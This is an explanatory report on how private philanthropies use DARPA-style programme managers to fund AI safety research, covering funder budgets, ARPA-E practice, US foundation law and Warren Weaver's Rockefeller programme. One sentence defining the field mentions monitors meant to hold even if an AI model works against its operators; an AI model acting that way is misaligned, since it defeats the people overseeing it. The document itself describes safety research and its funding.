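# Philanthropic programme managers and the funding of AI safety science

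## Research grants, programme managers and who pays for AI safety research

In research funding, a programme manager designs a research programme, picks its projects and steers them while they run. The job took its best-known form at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. Several private philanthropies have since borrowed parts of the role, under titles such as programme director, fund director or grantmaker. Some of these philanthropies fund research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a young field in which a handful of donors supply most of the philanthropic money.

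### The conventional research grant

Most public funding for academic science instead begins with a scientist, who chooses a question, writes a proposal setting out the methods, staff and budget, and submits it through a university to a public agency such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) or the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Agency staff then recruit reviewers from the same field. At NIH, a few reviewers study each application closely before a larger panel meets, discusses the stronger ones and scores them from 1 (the best) to 9. The agency ranks the proposals by average score and funds those near the top until the money runs out, though officials have some discretion to fund a lower-ranked project they consider important.

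The grant commonly runs for three to five years. The scientist reports once a year, and agency staff seldom step in while the reports look sound. If an early result suggests an unexpected direction, the scientist can usually pursue it. This is called investigator-initiated research, because the applicant chooses the question. Public agencies also fund some directed research, in which the funder sets the question or the goal. They often do this through a call for proposals, a published invitation to apply for money on stated topics, which many funders call a "request for proposals" (RFP).

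Peer review stops one official from deciding alone and leaves technical judgement to people who know the field. But averaging reviewers' scores can favour a solid proposal over a daring one. Suppose three reviewers score proposals on a scale where 1 is best. They give a daring proposal 1, 1 and 7, and a solid one 2, 2 and 3. The solid one ranks higher, with an average of 2.3 against 3.0, even though two of the three reviewers gave the daring one the best possible score. *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), cites studies in which federal funding decisions tended to be risk-averse even under a mandate to back innovative research. IFP is a Washington think tank and was arguing for privately managed research organisations, so its reading favours that case. It proposes giving control of the money to whoever designs the research, and cites Arati Prabhakar,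 a former director of DARPA, who says this is a big part of why DARPA works.

### The ARPA model in outline

The US Department of Defense set up DARPA, then called ARPA, in February 1958 through Directive 5105.15, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, according to DARPA's *History and Timeline*. Its first programmes included rockets, among them a launch vehicle from Wernher von Braun's team that later went to NASA, the new civilian space agency. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, as Van Atta notes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*. Other US government bodies have since copied its design for energy research (ARPA-E) and intelligence (IARPA).

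In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues reduce the ARPA model to two elements, administrative flexibility and programme directors' authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively. They consider the model suited only to mission-oriented research on "nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". Many technologies follow an S-curve as they mature, in which progress is slow at first, then speeds up, then levels off. A nascent S-curve is still in the slow early stage, when nobody can be sure that faster progress will come. An innovation system is inefficient when existing firms and funders would not carry a promising idea forward unaided.

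Managers come from industry, universities or government. They "typically serve less than five years", according to DARPA's *Program Managers*, and the agency says the short term creates a sense of urgency. The manager conceives a programme, defines the technical challenge and sets milestones. In the strict sense, milestones are results agreed in advance that must be met for payments to continue. Projects typically run for four to six years with defined measures of success, according to the chapter *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, so a manager may well leave before the work ends.

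The manager assembles a portfolio of projects that depend on one another. *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* describes a simple case in which the desired technology needs several hardware components and some software. The manager may pay several teams, each responsible for one important part, and later pay someone to join the parts together or demonstrate the result. A review panel that ranks proposals is badly placed to assemble such a portfolio because it judges each one on its own. Only someone with the whole design in mind can see that a middling proposal for a missing component may be worth more to the programme than a second brilliant proposal for a component that another team is already working on.

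DARPA is a small organisation. In 2016 it had about 220 government employees, nearly 100 of them programme managers, and about 250 research and development programmes, or two or three per manager.

A conventional grant and a DARPA project differ in two ways, which Fuchs (2019), in *ARPA*, plots on separate axes. One axis is whether the idea comes from the investigator or from the funder's mission. The other covers what happens after the money is awarded, from freedom for the investigator to empowered programme staff. A funder can move along one axis without moving along the other. For instance, many funders choose the topic, issue a call for proposals and then leave the scientists alone. A foundation may therefore use DARPA's vocabulary but adopt much less of its practice.

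### What AI safety research is, and why donors and companies pay for it

AI safety research is technical work on understanding, predicting and preventing harmful behaviour of AI systems. Some researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, a field called interpretability. Others write tests for dangerous abilities, or design monitors and restrictions meant to hold even if a model works against its operators. AI governance, which deals with laws, standards and treaties, is separate from this research, as is advocacy for such measures. Funders often pay for all of these from one budget, so their published totals don't clearly show how much goes to technical research.

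The field was tiny until recently. 80,000 Hours estimates in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that donors gave about $9 million for AI safety work in 2017. (80,000 Hours is a careers charity whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field.) Philanthropy became so important partly for commercial reasons. AI companies have good reason to pay for research that makes their own products reliable, and the leading ones employ safety teams. They have less reason to pay for a method that every competitor can copy, and even less to pay for a finding that might delay a release. Outside researchers who want to check a company's claims also have an obvious reason to seek funding elsewhere.

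Companies pay for some outside work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million in late 2023 with philanthropies including Schmidt Sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In October 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA committed five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Governments also fund research. AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the NSF, offers US universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include several AI companies and philanthropies.

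The last three examples come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest whose compiler describes many of its numbers as best guesses. Manifund is itself a small funder, an online platform where applicants post proposals in public. The table below lists the larger philanthropic funders from the 1 November 2026 edition. "Staff" means the estimated number of full-time AI safety posts.

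| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Open Philanthropy until November 2025; money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M | 18 |
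| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit, also an investor | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | British non-profit with more than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Money from Jaan Tallinn, and in 2026 also from Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M | 1 |
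| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | 2 |

The rows add up to about $560 million for 2025, nearly three quarters of it from Coefficient, and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are too high by an unknown amount because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. The rows also represent fewer separate donors than their names suggest, since Moskovitz's money funds three of the nine and Tallinn's funds two.

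The forecasts for 2026 deserve less trust than the figures for 2025. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that Longview would grant about $350 million in the year, by doubling the growth in its published lifetime total between January and June (from $89 million to $266 million). By November the estimate was $200 million, based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is even less precise. The foundation reported in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a category that also includes biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, but it had not published a list of recipients by November. More money may come from Anthropic's staff and founders after the company's stock market listing in November 2026, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's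 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

### How much Coefficient Giving spends

Coefficient Giving reports a lower figure for 2025 than the one in the table. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025. The bulletin's summer edition gives about $400 million for 2025, and its November edition gives $409 million.

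Most of the gap probably arises because the two totals count different grants. The bulletin's compiler added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks, which include risks other than AI. Coefficient's $351 million covers technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training programmes, events and similar work that bring people into the field. It seems to exclude grants for AI policy.

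The public lists must also leave out some grants, because Coefficient's figure for those three kinds of work is higher than the public total for its whole AI fund. 80,000 Hours gives "over $400 million" for 2025, a number Coefficient supplied privately. The figures would be consistent if $351 million excludes policy work and the larger number includes it, but no public breakdown confirms this. For a reader interested in research, $351 million is the better starting point, though it also includes a good deal of training and security work.

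Funding has grown steeply since then. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. These commitments can cover several years of spending. One recent grant gives Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, more than $70 million over two years, and another gives the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three. Coefficient, which also advises other philanthropists, still considers the field short of money and has urged such donors to enter it.

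### Passive and active grantmaking

Only two of the nine funders in the table, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, take general applications, and together they account for about 6 per cent of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient publishes calls on particular topics but finds most of its grants through its own research. Schmidt Sciences accepts proposals only in response to its calls, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests. Funders' staff therefore make much of the choice about what to study before anyone applies.

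Coefficient's staff distinguish between passive and active grantmaking. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance team defines passive grantmaking as investigating renewals and incoming applications. Active grantmaking means identifying a project or organisation that would fill a critical gap, finding a suitable founder and persuading that person to take the money and build it. The founder's strengths and views then reshape the plan. Active grantmaking takes much more staff time than judging applications, according to the post.

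Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explains that Coefficient has moved towards active grantmaking because many gaps remained for which no good application had come in. A call for proposals falls somewhere between active and passive grantmaking. The staff who run it judge the applications they receive, as a passive grantmaker does, but they have already written down what kinds of proposals they want.

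Active grantmaking also differs from the ARPA model once a project has started. A grantmaker may conceive an organisation, recruit its founder and then leave the research entirely to that founder, whereas a DARPA manager continues to steer the research. Private funders can choose how much of the ARPA model to adopt, since no statute obliges them to convene a panel or follow a ranked list. Some have given one expert a budget, a goal and wide discretion over who gets the money. This raises the question of how such discretion affects the research and the field around it.

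## Which powers of an ARPA programme manager a private funder can grant

If a programme manager's authority means the decisions that person can take without anyone else's consent, DARPA's managers have less of it than their reputation suggests. The director and deputy director must approve each new programme. The director and the head of the manager's office must also agree before the agency supports or ends a project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). But managers take the initiative in these decisions and have more say in them than their counterparts at other agencies. Matt Hepburn, a DARPA programme manager, says in *Innovation at DARPA* (2016), the agency's account of its own methods, "We have extraordinary latitude as long as we can defend it."

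That latitude covers several different powers. A foundation can give a manager some of them by internal memo. Others depend on the terms the funding recipient will accept, and two depend on institutions that no foundation controls.

### Choosing the problem

A DARPA manager may spend months working out what a programme should attempt. The manager visits laboratories, holds workshops and sometimes issues a formal request for information, which researchers answer fairly openly because DARPA promises to keep the replies private. The manager must then answer a list of questions called the Heilmeier Catechism, after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s. The answers must explain, without jargon, what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today and what is new in the approach. They also cover who would care, the risks, the cost and the "exams" that would show success midway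 and at the end.

The manager defends this case inside one of DARPA's technical offices and then before an agency-wide council. The director and deputy make the final decision, which DARPA says guards against the weak compromises that committee votes can produce. Their power is mostly to refuse programmes. An office director who wants a particular programme has to find a manager who is able and eager to run it, or drop the idea.

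Programme managers often find good subjects through informal conversations. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, 2010) draws on more than fifty interviews to describe how managers in DARPA's microelectronics office worked in the 1990s. Two researchers had separately told one manager about the electronic properties of silicon-germanium, an alloy used in faster chips. When one of them had only two data points, the manager told him that "two dots don't make a program", received a third by fax the next day and sent him a small sum. The manager also phoned a scientist at IBM, learned that the company was looking at the same effect, and gave the company about $2 million. For a while the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing. DARPA then required the researchers it paid to present their work to one another at workshops.

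ARPA-E, the energy agency that copied DARPA's design, has this division of labour written into its statute, which PolicyRisk's *Advanced Research Projects Agency—energy* reproduces. Programme directors set research goals, while the agency's director approves every new programme and must avoid duplicating other government research. ARPA-E may fund a project only if the applicant has made a real attempt to find private money or shows that the project isn't commercially viable on its own.

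A private funder has no such duties, so its board can name a field and leave the choice of problem to the manager. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team seems to work roughly like this. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) describes the team's strategy as underdeveloped and writes that even junior grantmakers can help shape it. Mendel was recruiting at the time and so had a reason to play up the job's freedom. Still, the team had three grant investigators and expected to give over $140 million that year, so each must have had considerable discretion.

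### Choosing projects against reviewers' advice

DARPA managers may ask for peer review but don't have to. In *The DARPA Model*, a collection of essays on the agency, a former manager recalls appointing a few government employees to read the proposals and leading their review. The manager took their ranked list to the director, who decided how far down the list to fund. This resembles an ordinary agency's procedure, except that the manager picked the reviewers and helped rank the proposals.

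DARPA sometimes overrules its experts. An engineer once proposed vehicle armour to improve survival in roadside bomb attacks fivefold. The agency's advisers called the idea crazy and thought a twofold improvement was probably the limit. DARPA funded it anyway and reports a tenfold improvement. This account comes from the agency's own brochure, which doesn't list cases where the experts were right.

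ARPA-E often departs from its reviewers' scores. For the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), consultants worked out which projects would have won if the agency had funded applications in order of average score until each programme's money ran out. Of the projects ARPA-E actually chose, 49 per cent would have missed out, and the share ranged from about 30 to 91 per cent between programmes. When two applications had the same average score, the one whose scores varied more was more likely to win, so the agency was willing to back proposals that averaging tends to reject.

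Reviewers still had some influence, since successful applications averaged 3.7 out of 5 and unsuccessful ones 3.3. The typical application had only three reviews, so small differences in rank mean little, and some of the 49 per cent probably reflect choices between proposals that were about equally good. The assessment found no sign so far that projects chosen this way did worse. Formally, only ARPA-E's director can make a funding decision. The programme directors recommend projects, although the statute describes them as selecting them.

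A foundation can give a programme manager full power to decide on ordinary grants to charities and universities. Mendel reports being trusted to make decisions based on an "inside view", a personal reading of the technical case, whatever the balance of outside opinion.

### Setting budgets and milestones

ARPA-E negotiates money and milestones with researchers after it selects their project. Awards in the period that the National Academies studied averaged $2.3 million, and the largest was $9.1 million. The researchers report every quarter, and the programme director rates the project green, yellow or red. If they miss a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may then lower the target, postpone it or drop it. If they meet one easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The share with any change to their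 milestones is probably higher, because the agency's database did not reliably record changes to the content of existing ones.

Strict milestones can also affect who takes part. Tony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, tied payments to milestones that projects typically had to meet within six to nine months. Many calls also required universities and start-ups to join teams with large established suppliers. Fuchs reports that universities' share of DARPA's funding fell by nearly half. The milestones were not the only cause, since the agency also classified more of its research and restricted the role of foreign citizens in the same years.

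Public agencies need special permission to bargain freely. In 1989, Congress gave DARPA the power to sign "other transactions", which are agreements other than procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. The government's procurement regulations don't apply to them, and Congress wanted to reach companies that could not or would not deal with those regulations. The 1994 agreement for Global Hawk, an unmanned aircraft, had a two-page description of the desired performance, such as flying at 60,000 feet and staying up for 24 hours, instead of the long list of specifications in a normal military contract. The only firm requirement was a price of no more than $10 million per aircraft, and the contractor could decide how to meet it. ARPA-E can also use other transactions. Most of DARPA's awards are still fairly traditional contracts.

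A private funder needs no exemption from federal procurement rules because they don't cover its spending. It can also raise a budget as easily as set one. Mendel describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing power and, after several conversations about more ambitious plans, shared a $1 million grant with a colleague.

The funder does have to choose the type of agreement. With a grant, it gives money for a stated purpose, and if the researchers pursue that purpose honestly and find nothing, it usually has no claim against them. With a contract for services, the funder buys something definite, such as a set of tests by a certain date, and can withhold payment or sue if it isn't delivered. The two overlap in practice, since a grant agreement can also release money in instalments that depend on milestones. Either way, the funder has to settle the terms before it pays. A university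 may take months to negotiate unusual terms, which is why Wellcome Leap, a health funder built on the ARPA model, has institutions sign a standard contract in advance.

### What US foundation law requires

Many rich Americans give through a private foundation, a charity whose money usually comes from one family or company. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax law, limits how such a foundation can spend. Grants to public charities, which include nearly all American universities, are straightforward. If the recipient is a company or a new group without charitable status, the foundation must exercise what the law calls expenditure responsibility. This means that it has to:

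- look into the recipient before paying;
- sign a written agreement that restricts the money to a charitable purpose;
- collect regular reports on how the recipient spends it;
- report the grant to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

The same steps apply to a foreign organisation unless the foundation establishes that the organisation is the equivalent of an American public charity. This affects AI safety funding because several research groups in the field are British.

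A foundation that skips these steps owes a tax of 20 per cent of the grant. A foundation official who knowingly approved the grant can personally owe 5 per cent, up to $10,000. A company can receive a grant, but only for charitable work. A foundation could pay a start-up to build and publish a safety test that anyone can use, but it couldn't simply subsidise the start-up's product. These rules add little burden for a manager who wants milestones, because the law already requires a written purpose and regular reports.

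Grants to individuals are harder to make. If the money is for study, travel or a similar purpose, which covers most support for independent researchers, the foundation must choose recipients through an objective procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. The foundation needs this approval only once, not for each grant. Without it, a manager who meets a promising researcher at a conference cannot fund that person directly. Foundations usually get around this by paying a university or charity that agrees to host the project. Payments to a consultant who helps the foundation plan or evaluate its own programme generally don't count as grants.

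A donor can avoid these rules by giving through an ordinary company, but loses the tax deduction that a gift to a foundation earns. Some donors instead recommend grants from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity, but these funds cannot make grants to individuals.

### Moving money and ending projects

Benjamin Reinhardt's *Why does DARPA work?* argues that managers take control from directors, because a programme faces only one official checkpoint before launch, and from researchers, because managers can move money around quickly. Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020) quotes the passage. The single checkpoint is hard to reconcile with the need for senior agreement on each project. Perhaps that agreement is usually a formality once the director has approved the programme.

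The structure of DARPA's budget makes it easier to move money between projects. Congress divides defence research money into budget lines, and officials can move money within a line more easily than between lines. Each of DARPA's lines covers many projects, and the median line was worth over $200 million in 2022, according to *Execution Flexibility and Bridging the Valley of Death* by George Mason University's Center for Government Contracting.

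Cancellation is less common than DARPA's reputation might suggest. Reinhardt estimates that 10 per cent of projects are cancelled. ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6 per cent, and changed milestones far more often. DARPA did stop ALASA, a programme to launch small satellites from a high-flying aircraft. Tests showed that the launch vehicle's fuel was dangerously unstable, and commercial companies were already making launches cheaper, so DARPA ended development of the vehicle in late 2015.

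A foundation can give its manager at least as much freedom as an ARPA programme manager has over money it has not yet promised, unless a donor has restricted that money to one use. Once the foundation signs a grant agreement, the manager's freedom depends on its terms. The manager can stop a project midway only if the agreement allows it and some of the money is still unpaid. A funder that pays for three years at the start gives up this power, which may be sensible when a new organisation has to offer its staff secure jobs. ARPA-E faces a similar trade-off. It sets aside the full cost of a project in the first year in case Congress cuts its budget to zero, whereas DARPA can rely on annual allocations.

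### Hiring quickly for a fixed term

The law limits how long a DARPA manager can stay. *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the agency fill up to 140 posts outside the normal civil service rules. Each appointment lasts up to four years, and the director can extend it by up to two more. Since December 2024, pay for these posts can reach 150 per cent of the US Vice President's. Before then, the ceiling for all but five of them was the Vice President's pay.

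These exemptions let DARPA hire fast. One candidate met the managers in an office on a Wednesday and the agency's director that Friday, and had a badge, a security clearance and a desk by the following Monday. ARPA-E can appoint up to 120 people outside civil service law, with a lower pay ceiling. Its programme directors serve renewable terms of up to three years.

A drawback of fixed terms is that programme directors can leave before their projects end. About 70 per cent of the ARPA-E projects in the National Academies assessment changed programme director at least once, although the committee found no evidence that this harmed the projects.

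Private funders can copy all of this without anyone's permission. They can offer a three-year job and pay whatever is reasonable for the work. They can also keep a good manager for ten years, so only the funder can enforce the fixed term, and one that has struggled to find a suitable person may not want to.

### Getting results adopted

DARPA's managers are responsible for getting a new technology into use, which Hepburn says can take as much as five or ten years. They have the advantage of working for a department that buys technology. If a result is useful enough, one of the armed services may pay directly for its further development and deployment. DARPA also has an office that introduces managers to likely users. The manager Jeff Rogers, for instance, was developing a sensor to record the pressure waves from explosions, which can injure the brain. He described it to special forces soldiers,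 who told him they would never wear it. He changed the design after discussing with them what they would wear, and US forces were soon using 10,000 of the devices.

A foundation has no such customer, and neither does ARPA-E, which makes ARPA-E the closer precedent for philanthropy. ARPA-E gives each project an adviser on reaching the market. Young companies found this useful, especially university spin-outs, but firms with commercial experience reported little benefit. Sometimes another part of government takes over the funding. The Department of Energy's fossil fuel office, for example, later funded 3 of 15 projects from an ARPA-E programme on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants.

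AI companies are the ones that would have to adopt most new AI safety methods. A programme manager can pay for software that is easy to use, or bring company engineers in early to say what they would accept, as Rogers did with the soldiers. The manager can't order anything or promise a sale, but can still use funding to persuade them. One DARPA manager told Fuchs that IBM needed the validation of the agency's funding before it spent its own money. A grant from a respected philanthropy might have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one, because it may not lead to a defence contract.

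### Access to frontier models

Safety researchers outside AI companies also depend on those companies for the models they study, because a leading model costs far more to build than a research grant could cover.

How much this matters depends on the research. Anyone can pay to send prompts to a commercial model, which is enough for many tests of behaviour. Interpretability researchers usually need a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which the leading companies keep secret for their best models. Researchers can freely examine open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, but the findings may not hold for the strongest closed models. Some questions also require the training data or versions of the model saved partway through training. The company decides who sees these and on what conditions, which may include a say over publication. Its terms of use may also forbid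 provoking dangerous behaviour, which a safety test requires.

A government can require access to closed models by law or as a condition of buying them, but a foundation can only negotiate for it. The foundation can negotiate for all of its grantees together, so that each small team doesn't have to approach developers separately, and it can pay for the computing power to run open-weight models. But if a programme manager sets a milestone that requires access to a closed model, the project can miss it because the developer changed its mind.

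### Who has to agree, and for how long

The board of an American foundation is legally responsible for the foundation's spending, but can let staff approve grants, perhaps up to a certain size, and can withdraw that permission. Coefficient Giving has gone a long way towards delegation. In 2026 it announced that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It wanted to leave decisions with the people who know most about the grant and to cut delay. Twelve days after its first conversation about the idea, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

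Coefficient does not state a grant size above which more people must agree, and its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is not typical. A DARPA manager faces the hardest scrutiny once, before the programme starts, and can then plan a whole set of projects within an approved budget, whereas a Coefficient grantmaker needs a colleague's agreement for each grant. Coefficient's process is quicker for a single grant, but the grantmaker can be less sure that the next grant, which may depend on the first, will be approved.

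There is a good case that private managers can be freer than public ones. In the 1960s and 1970s DARPA's computing managers often found proposals by contacting researchers directly. The Good Science Project describes how new contracting laws changed that practice in the 1980s, when agencies had to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days before negotiating. A foundation's manager can still just pick up the phone. Politics intrudes less, too. In 2003 Congress restricted DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme, which aimed to find terrorists by searching a huge database, after critics called it a threat to Americans' privacy. Reinhardt later set out a plan for a private organisation with DARPA-style managers in *How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?*

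A private programme manager keeps their freedom only while the donor agrees. DARPA's managers have a similar problem, because much of their freedom rests on custom, which a new director can ignore. *Darpa takes 300 million hit* (2007), a news report, says that when Tony Tether was director, even the names of some research efforts needed his approval. It quotes a researcher as saying, "Nothing happens without his say-so." Even so, DARPA has a budget from Congress and a legal existence, and no single director can end either.

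A philanthropic programme may depend on a single source of money. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of the FTX Future Fund, which had supported AI safety among other causes, resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. A donor can also change priorities. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, withdrew from several fields that Open Philanthropy's staff had been funding. A manager is safer if the donor makes an irrevocable gift for the whole programme at the start, because a donor who loses interest can then withhold only future gifts.

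The table shows which powers a private funder can give its manager. "By contract" means the power depends on terms the recipient or another organisation accepts.

| Power | At DARPA or ARPA-E | At a private funder |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Manager proposes, director approves | Fully available |
| Choosing projects against reviewers' advice | Common, with the director's consent | Fully available; grants to individuals may need a procedure approved by the IRS |
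| Setting budgets | Manager proposes within an approved programme | Fully available |
| Setting and changing milestones | Manager negotiates with researchers | By contract |
| Moving uncommitted money | Fairly easy within a budget line | Fully available, unless a donor has restricted the money |
| Ending a project midway | Manager recommends, senior staff agree | By contract, and only while some money is unpaid |
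| Hiring quickly for a fixed term | Special legal exemptions | Fully available |
| Turning to a built-in customer for the results | DARPA yes, ARPA-E no | Unavailable |
| Studying closed frontier models | No automatic right, but government can legislate or bargain as a buyer | Unavailable as a right; by contract if the company agrees |

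## What the Rockefeller Foundation and Wellcome Leap did with programme managers

Private foundations gave budgets to expert managers long before DARPA existed. From 1932 Warren Weaver ran the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, then one of the largest patrons of American academic science. *The management of science* (Kohler, 1976) uses the foundation's archives to trace how Weaver chose a field, found people to work in it and defended the plan to the trustees. Wellcome Leap deliberately imitates DARPA. The Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, founded it in 2020 as a US non-profit, and Regina Dugan, a former director of DARPA, runs it.

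### How Weaver settled on biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities mostly gave universities buildings and endowments and let them decide what to study. The trustees feared that backing particular researchers according to a plan would look like dictating the course of science. One of the charities, the General Education Board, put $12.2 million into the natural sciences in the United States and earmarked about 1 per cent of it for research. By the middle of the decade, the universities had grown too large for the foundation to influence all of academic science with such gifts, so it had to concentrate on a smaller part. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and John D. Rockefeller's chief lawyer, merged the charities into one foundation with five divisions and gave the officer in charge of each division considerable freedom to plan.

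Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who took over the natural sciences division in 1930, wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned within a year. Max Mason, the foundation's president, then hired Weaver, a former colleague at the University of Wisconsin who had worked in mathematics and classical physics. Weaver believed that the future of physical science lay in its application to biology. Kohler concludes that the choice of field depended largely on who happened to get the post and what that person thought promising at the time.

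Weaver's first plan, in the autumn of 1932, also included the earth sciences, psychology and several branches of physics, chemistry and mathematics. Mason cut most of this, and the trustees dropped the earth sciences in 1934, when the Depression had sharply reduced the foundation's income. That left the physics and chemistry of "vital processes". Weaver presented this to the trustees as the start of a new science of man, and asked whether genetics might let people "breed, in the future, superior men". The eugenic promises and the hopes of quick cures gradually faded. In 1937 the medical division took over hormones, nutrition and sex research, and a year later Weaver coined the term "molecular biology" for the kind of work that remained.

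Within biology, Weaver looked for fields where extra money would make a visible difference. Nutrition was important, but government agencies and drug companies already supported it well, so in that field he confined himself to the chemistry of vitamins. Biophysics had few university posts, and building it up would have meant paying for professorships and laboratories for years. Biochemistry, genetics and the physiology of cells suited him best because they had capable researchers and well-defined problems but had barely begun to use the new instruments of physics.

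### Choosing scientists without a committee

Weaver had hoped to give universities large sums for their own research committees to distribute. The financial crisis of 1933–34 forced the foundation to suspend such grants, so he made project grants instead, of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. A typical grant paid physical scientists and biologists to work together on applying a physical technique to a biological problem. For example, Harold Urey and a group at Columbia University received money for biological experiments with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. At first he relied on committees of the National Research Council, which represented American scientists, but as he gained confidence he sought out applicants himself.

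*A postwar guide to winning a science grant* (Barany, 2018) describes a booklet of advice that Weaver wrote for new officers in 1946. Officers had to travel widely, get to know scientists at home as well as at work, and record their conversations in official diaries. Weaver preferred "sitting on stools and smoking with them" to formal interviews, and compared reliance on reference letters and expert evaluations to "buying out of a catalogue". The trustees made the final decision, but an officer's opinion could determine whether an application succeeded. Weaver suggested that officers disguise this by referring to a nonexistent "committee", and advised them never to explain a rejection.

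This way of working left plenty of room for prejudice. Weaver told officers that a woman needed a considerably stronger case than a man to win a fellowship, because he assumed she would probably marry and leave science. He wrote that race and religion were irrelevant in themselves, but that officers should consider them if they might limit a candidate's future as a leader. In practice, the foundation would discriminate against candidates because others already did. Rejected applicants could hardly object, because they weren't told why they had been turned down.

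Most of Weaver's influence came before the grant. The Rockefeller Archive Center says that his staff identified researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological questions. According to Kohler, Weaver could often shape a project discreetly at this stage, but he did not supervise the research in detail. Like a DARPA manager, he could choose a problem and recruit people, but he steered the research much less once it began.

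### The objections of 1934

Two years into the programme, Fosdick led a review of the whole foundation and asked outside scientists what they thought of Weaver's plan. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, was the most hostile. He argued that such a plan would shut out some areas of research and draw scientists into others for the sake of the grants. He thought it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology, and was disturbed that the men in charge were "so completely 'sold' to the program". Henry Dakin, a chemist with a private laboratory, wanted less planning and "more scientific opportunism". David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, supported the programme but expected it to take decades of painstaking work to solve anything very important.

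Fosdick took the danger seriously. He observed in his report that a foundation's money gives it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour", because institutions will develop a zeal for whatever it announces an interest in. But he considered the question of planned research settled and kept the programme. The review required the foundation to save money, so it cut fellowships outside its chosen fields and abolished the grants that universities could spend as they liked. As a result, Weaver and his fellow officers had more control than before.

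### How much credit the programme deserves

The programme ran from 1933 to 1951. It paid for some of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States, very fast centrifuges used to study large molecules such as proteins. It also supported early work with isotopes as chemical tracers, Linus Pauling's research on chemical bonds, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's research on how genes control the chemistry of cells. In 1936 Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the money had increased the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature. He thought the programme's real success lay in the research that would not have happened without it, and he named Pauling and several others as the best evidence.

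Historians still disagree about how large that impact was. *A report on scientific branch creation*, an online forum post by a non-historian, makes the most generous claim, that Weaver "basically created" molecular biology by funding it very early. Kohler argues more narrowly that the grants changed the direction of certain disciplines, above all biochemistry, because Weaver passed over its older leaders and backed chemists, physicists and physiologists from outside. A new generation of biochemists, many of them from the programme, then knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. But Kohler sees nothing new in Weaver's basic idea, which reformers in several branches of biology were already promoting.

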